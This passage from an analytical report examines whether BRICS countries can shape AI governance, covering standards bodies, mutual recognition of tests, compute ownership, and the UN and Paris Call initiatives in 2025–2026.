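| Sovereignty | 0 (10) | 1 (4) | 0 (5) | 0 (6) | 1 (9) | 2 (13) |
| Inclusiveness | 1 (11) | 2 (9) | 2 (14) | 3 (14) | 4 (18) | 3 (32) |
| Fairness | 0 (5) | 1 (3) | 2 (6) | 0 (14) | 2 (21) | 1 (37) |

The paper concludes that sovereignty changed from a mainly political idea in 2020 into part of the technology agenda by 2025. The numbers are too small to show this. Sovereignty appears only twice in technology passages in 2025, and one of those references is about telecommunications in space. Similarly, one of the two references to inclusiveness in 2021 is about tourism.

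The share of references to the three ideas that appeared in technology passages fell from 25 per cent in 2021 (4 of 16) to about 7 per cent in 2025 (6 of 82). BRICS leaders were using these words far more often by then, but mostly about other subjects. The count also leaves out the separate Rio statement on AI, which is better evidence for the paper's argument than anything in the table.

Their broader conclusion is more convincing. They find that BRICS relies on "soft law", meaning non-binding declarations and codes, and that its members want to coordinate their positions in international forums rather than create a common regulator. The Rio statement and the much shorter 2026 texts fit this description.

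### Technical standards

A technical standard is a detailed specification that companies and regulators can share, such as a method for measuring how often a face-recognition system makes mistakes. Most are voluntary, but they can still matter a great deal because governments refer to them in laws and contracts.

The heads of the BRICS countries' national standards bodies met in Bengaluru in July 2026 and agreed on a memorandum of understanding. In a 2025 declaration, the bodies had welcomed negotiations on a draft. According to News On AIR's *BRICS nations to sign MoU on standardisation in Bengaluru* (2026), the memorandum covers sharing information and good practice, technical collaboration and training. Ease My Prep's *India Hosts BRICS National Standards Bodies Meeting in Bengaluru* (2026), an exam-preparation summary, says that most of the bodies signed and the others were waiting for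 approval at home.

The memorandum is about standards in general, although Outlook Business (2026) reports that AI standards were on the meeting's agenda. China Daily's *BRICS pivotal in formulating AI rules* (2026) therefore exaggerates when it describes the agreement as the group's first joint attempt to set international AI standards. Iran proposed adding AI, cybersecurity and data governance to the text, which suggests that the draft did not yet cover them. The head of Iran's standards body said the other countries had received the idea well and would consider it, according to ANI's *Iran Proposes AI, Green Standards, Trade Boost at BRICS Summit* (2026).

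One aim of the memorandum is to give BRICS members more weight at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC. Both have many Western members, so BRICS is not trying to bypass the West on standards. ANI's *BRICS Standardisation Framework* (2026) reports that India's minister for consumer affairs, Pralhad Joshi, said at the meeting that India had aligned 98 per cent of its standards with global benchmarks. Having done that work, India has little reason to want a rival set.

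Eleven countries that vote together can have influence at ISO. A draft standard fails there if more than a quarter of the votes are against it, and it also needs the support of two-thirds of the members taking part in the relevant committee. Suppose 40 national bodies, all committee members, voted on a standard for auditing AI systems. The 11 BRICS votes would be 27.5 per cent of the total, enough to block it. To pass a standard of their own, the BRICS countries could have no more than 10 votes against it, so they would have to persuade 19 other countries to vote in favour.

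The members would first have to agree among themselves and send experts, often for several years, to the committees that draft the standards. China can easily afford this, but Ethiopia may not be able to. Without help for the smaller members, a common BRICS position on AI standards could be largely China's.

### Accepting each other's tests

Under mutual recognition, a regulator accepts a certificate from another country instead of repeating the test. If a laboratory in São Paulo had certified an AI system that reads chest X-rays, the developer could sell it in India without paying for a second test. Agonnoude and colleagues recommend something like this for BRICS, as does Jiang Tianjiao. In Bengaluru, Iran also proposed that members recognise each other's certificates for goods in general, but this too was only a proposal.

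Mutual recognition is difficult when countries regulate for different reasons. Agonnoude et al. compare AI policy in the five founding members and find large differences, which the group's expansion has increased. The table covers four of the five and the United Arab Emirates, whose priorities Jiang describes.

| Country | Main aims | How it regulates AI |
|---|---|---|
| China | Security, state control and technology exports | Strict rules, especially on content |
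| Brazil | Human rights, ethics and less inequality | A rights-based AI bill introduced in 2023, alongside data-protection law |
| India | Start-ups and wide access | Light regulation and voluntary guidelines |
| Russia | Replacing foreign technology and protecting critical systems | Supervised trials under relaxed rules; sensitive data must stay in Russia |
| United Arab Emirates | Computing power that runs on green energy | A non-binding AI charter from 2024, alongside data-protection law |

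A Chinese certificate might show that a chatbot avoids content that is illegal in China. That would not help a Brazilian regulator who wanted to know whether the chatbot gave worse answers to poor or Black users. In India, where the guidelines are voluntary, the developer might not need a certificate.

Narrow technical tests are a more realistic place to start. Regulators in Brazil and China could agree on how to measure whether a model resists known cyberattacks, or how often it misreads a prescription. Each country would still decide under its own law whether the results were good enough.

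Two or three members may make more progress than all eleven together. In September 2025, Russia and China set up a working group on AI. According to Agonnoude and colleagues, its tasks include making the two countries' AI systems compatible, coordinating research on language models and creating joint "sandboxes", in which companies can try out new technology under supervision and relaxed rules. If this works, other members could join, though Russia and China would already have designed the arrangements.

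Some members have not settled their own rules. In April 2026, South Africa's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew a draft national AI policy because at least six of its 67 academic references did not exist. His department had used generative AI to draft the policy without checking the results. South Africa could still help write common BRICS principles, but foreign regulators would find it hard to recognise South African tests before the country had decided what to test for.

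### Do the members share a "third way" at home?

Master's students at the Geneva Graduate Institute looked for a shared approach by comparing national policies in Brazil, India, Indonesia and Singapore (Bernhardt, Savelli and colleagues, 2026). Indonesia belongs to both BRICS and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), while Singapore belongs only to ASEAN. Their paper, *AI Governance at a Cross-Roads in ASEAN and BRICS*, takes the term "third way" from the academic literature, where it means a mixture of approaches that follows neither a Western model nor the Chinese one.

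The students found no uniform third way among the four countries. They first analysed each country's AI strategies, laws and related policies, then held 20 interviews with policymakers, experts, practitioners and people from civil society. They examined each country separately, compared the four, and finally asked how each fitted into its regional group.

The literature they review helps explain why. Common commitments in both ASEAN and BRICS are not binding, so what each government does, and how fast, depends on its domestic priorities. Brazil, for example, presents itself as a regulator that protects rights but often relies on temporary task forces and foreign technology companies to carry out its policies. India wants technological self-reliance but works closely with private companies and uses foreign infrastructure.

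Twenty interviews average five per country, enough to find disagreements but not to measure how common each view is. The students also chose countries with published strategies and regional influence, so their cases do not represent either group as a whole. They did not study China or Russia, but including them would almost certainly have made the policies look even less uniform, so the omission does not weaken the main finding.

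They cite a planned Indian AI regulator, which legislation would create, as an example of binding law, but India concluded in its November 2025 guidelines that it did not need a separate AI law for now.

### Who owns the machines

Even if BRICS countries agreed on rules, they might lack the power to apply them to technology that others own. *Who Writes AI's Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?*, an opinion article from the South African Institute of International Affairs (SAIIA), argues that the owners of the infrastructure set the terms for everyone else. A country can pass a data-protection law and publish an AI strategy, but a foreign supplier may still decide what runs on its servers, how much it costs and who loses access.

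According to SAIIA, the United States and China together host about 86 per cent of the world's data-centre capacity. The other ten BRICS members share the remaining 14 per cent with Europe, Japan and the rest of the world. The United States alone has about three-quarters of the high-performance computing used to train advanced AI. Africa has about 1 per cent of data-centre capacity, and most of that runs existing models rather than training new ones.

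The SAIIA article goes too far in concluding that only owners can write rules. The European Union owns few of the large cloud platforms, but its rules still affect American companies because those companies want European customers. The article is more persuasive on what happens when a supplier decides to leave or its government orders it to. A Brazilian court can fine an American cloud company that stays in Brazil, but it cannot make the company sell Brazil more computing power.

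SAIIA sees no prospect of a common BRICS rulebook and thinks the members would do better to bargain together. It wants the New Development Bank, which the BRICS countries founded, to finance shared computing and help members get access to chips as a group. For example, if Brazil, India and South Africa each wanted 5,000 advanced chips, they could order 15,000 together and ask for a lower price, earlier delivery and guaranteed repairs.

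A BRICS group that bought chips jointly would still be buying from American companies that need U.S. government permission to export. If Russia or Iran joined the order, Western sanctions would probably prevent the sale. The group would therefore work best if it excluded both countries, unless it bought Chinese chips, which are in short supply.

Plans for shared computing are at an early stage. In June, science academies from ten countries discussed it along with joint data platforms and multilingual models, according to *INSA convenes BRICS Science Academies Forum on AI for sustainable development* (2026). Jiang proposes a network of "BRICS Computing Nodes" in the Middle East, Southeast Asia, Africa and South America, and a service to match countries with spare capacity to those that need it. He also warns that members' different data security rules will hinder sharing. A hospital in Indonesia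 could not use a computing centre in the Emirates if Indonesian law required its patients' records to stay in the country.

China has made more progress with training and business contacts. China Daily reports that the China-BRICS Artificial Intelligence Development and Cooperation Center, which Xi announced in 2024, has held 55 events to match AI companies with customers or suppliers and trained 105 senior officials from 58 countries. That averages fewer than two officials per country, who may take useful ideas home but could hardly run a national system for testing AI.

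### Does the size of BRICS give it power?

Supporters of a BRICS approach often begin with the group's size. BRICS countries have about half of the world's people, and no large AI company would want to lose that many potential customers.

*India's BRICS Presidency 2026* (Kumar and Varshney, 2026) argues that India should use its year as chair to shape a common framework. The paper, whose authors work with an Indian research institute that studies developing countries, proposes a BRICS AI Council to coordinate policy, with room for companies, academics and civil society. It also calls for standards that let different national systems work together, so that digital sovereignty does not split the market. The leaders' September declaration, as reported, does not create such a council.

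China Daily's experts make a more political case. Jiang Qingquan of Xiamen University of Technology argues that global discussions have focused on security and neglected the development gap. In his view, BRICS makes other countries ask how everyone can get access to AI before they discuss how to regulate it. This is a fair criticism of some Western discussions, but an odd argument for having BRICS write the rules, since it puts regulation second.

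The newspaper also quotes Jiang Tianjiao, a researcher in Shanghai, who says the members complement one another well: China has a complete AI industry and open models, Russia and India have skilled people, and Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa have many uses for the technology. He is more cautious in his policy brief, where he writes that members disagree about the risks of AI and depend on developed countries' technology to very different degrees, and that reconciling their approaches will be a significant challenge.

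The European Union shows why population alone is not enough. It has about 450 million people, roughly a ninth of the BRICS total, but companies around the world take its AI Act into account. Scholars call this the "Brussels effect", in which a company may change a product everywhere rather than make a separate version for Europe. It works because a single law covers the whole European market and authorities can fine companies that break it. A company that ignored a BRICS declaration would not lose access to any customers.

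BRICS would need unanimous support to adopt a similar law and, with no permanent secretariat, would have nobody to enforce it. Its members can make binding commitments when they want to, as the five members at the time did in 2014 when they signed a treaty to create the New Development Bank. But it is easier for governments to agree to lend money together than to let each other help decide what their citizens may see online.

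India does not seem to want such a law anyway. According to an opinion article published by NDTV, India is unlikely to push for a BRICS "digital bloc" against the West and will probably prefer voluntary arrangements. China has another option in WAICO, which seven BRICS members have agreed to join and which can decide by a two-thirds majority if consensus fails.

Members could still use the size of their markets by passing similar national laws. Brazil, India and Indonesia have nearly two billion people between them. If all three required developers to report serious AI incidents on the same form within, say, 72 hours, companies would probably build one reporting system for all three. The three governments would only need to agree on the form and the deadline. They would not need permission from the other eight members, and each could enforce the rule in its own courts.

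Rules on the most dangerous systems would be much harder to make without the West. Mithun MK points out that the BRICS Declaration recognised AI risks but put no restraint on frontier development. MK wants companies to accept independent evaluators who can see their training systems and incident reports, and governments to agree on capability levels that trigger more tests or a temporary halt. A BRICS treaty could impose these measures on DeepSeek or Moonshot in China. It could not send inspectors into OpenAI or Anthropic in California, although members could refuse to let those companies sell uninspected models.

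### The UN and the Paris Call

In Rio, BRICS leaders asked for the UN to be at the centre of global AI governance. They did not say they wanted to write the rules without the West, and the United States and European countries are UN members too. Each country has one vote in the General Assembly, whatever its population, so the eleven BRICS members have 11 of the 193 votes, or under 6 per cent. With the ten partner countries, they have 21. They can start a campaign, but they need the support of many other developing countries to win a vote.

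The General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits but do not prescribe policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments and others discuss what to do. Neither can order a country or company to do anything. Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November 2026 that the dialogue gives every country a voice and the panel gives them all the same evidence, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

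Guterres wants countries to go further. On 23 November, at the end of an AI safety summit in Barbados, he asked them to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also called for independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) says countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight.

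Guterres's speech to the Security Council was far more specific about safety than any BRICS text. He called for common minimum requirements for frontier AI and common methods of checking its risks. He also wanted governments to hold AI companies accountable, as they do the makers of aircraft and medicines. In Rio, BRICS leaders called for independent audits, but mainly to detect bias.

The summit in Barbados also combined safety with access, and BRICS governments tend to put access first. Participants wanted an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. They proposed regional pools of GPUs, paid for by governments, businesses and philanthropists, to give every country a basic level of computing power. A government could support both ideas without choosing between development and safety.

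A smaller group of six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies had already signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. China did not sign, and since only four countries besides France and Canada did, at least seven of the eleven BRICS members stayed out.

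The Paris Call is no more binding than the Rio statement, and the few governments that signed it represent far fewer people than the BRICS governments do. Its advantage is that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also signed. If these companies keep their promise to share alerts, they could warn governments about a dangerous fault in a model before it causes harm elsewhere. BRICS has no similar promise from any company, Chinese or American. But the American and Chinese governments did not sign the Paris Call, and neither did Google or Meta.

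Only the UN includes all these governments, but Washington has rejected global AI governance, so Guterres may not get his framework within a year. His deadline of November 2027 falls in China's year as BRICS chair. If BRICS leaders still want the common position they promised in Rio to seek, they could use the 2027 summit to agree on what the framework should require, such as which models need outside testing and who should pay for the tests.
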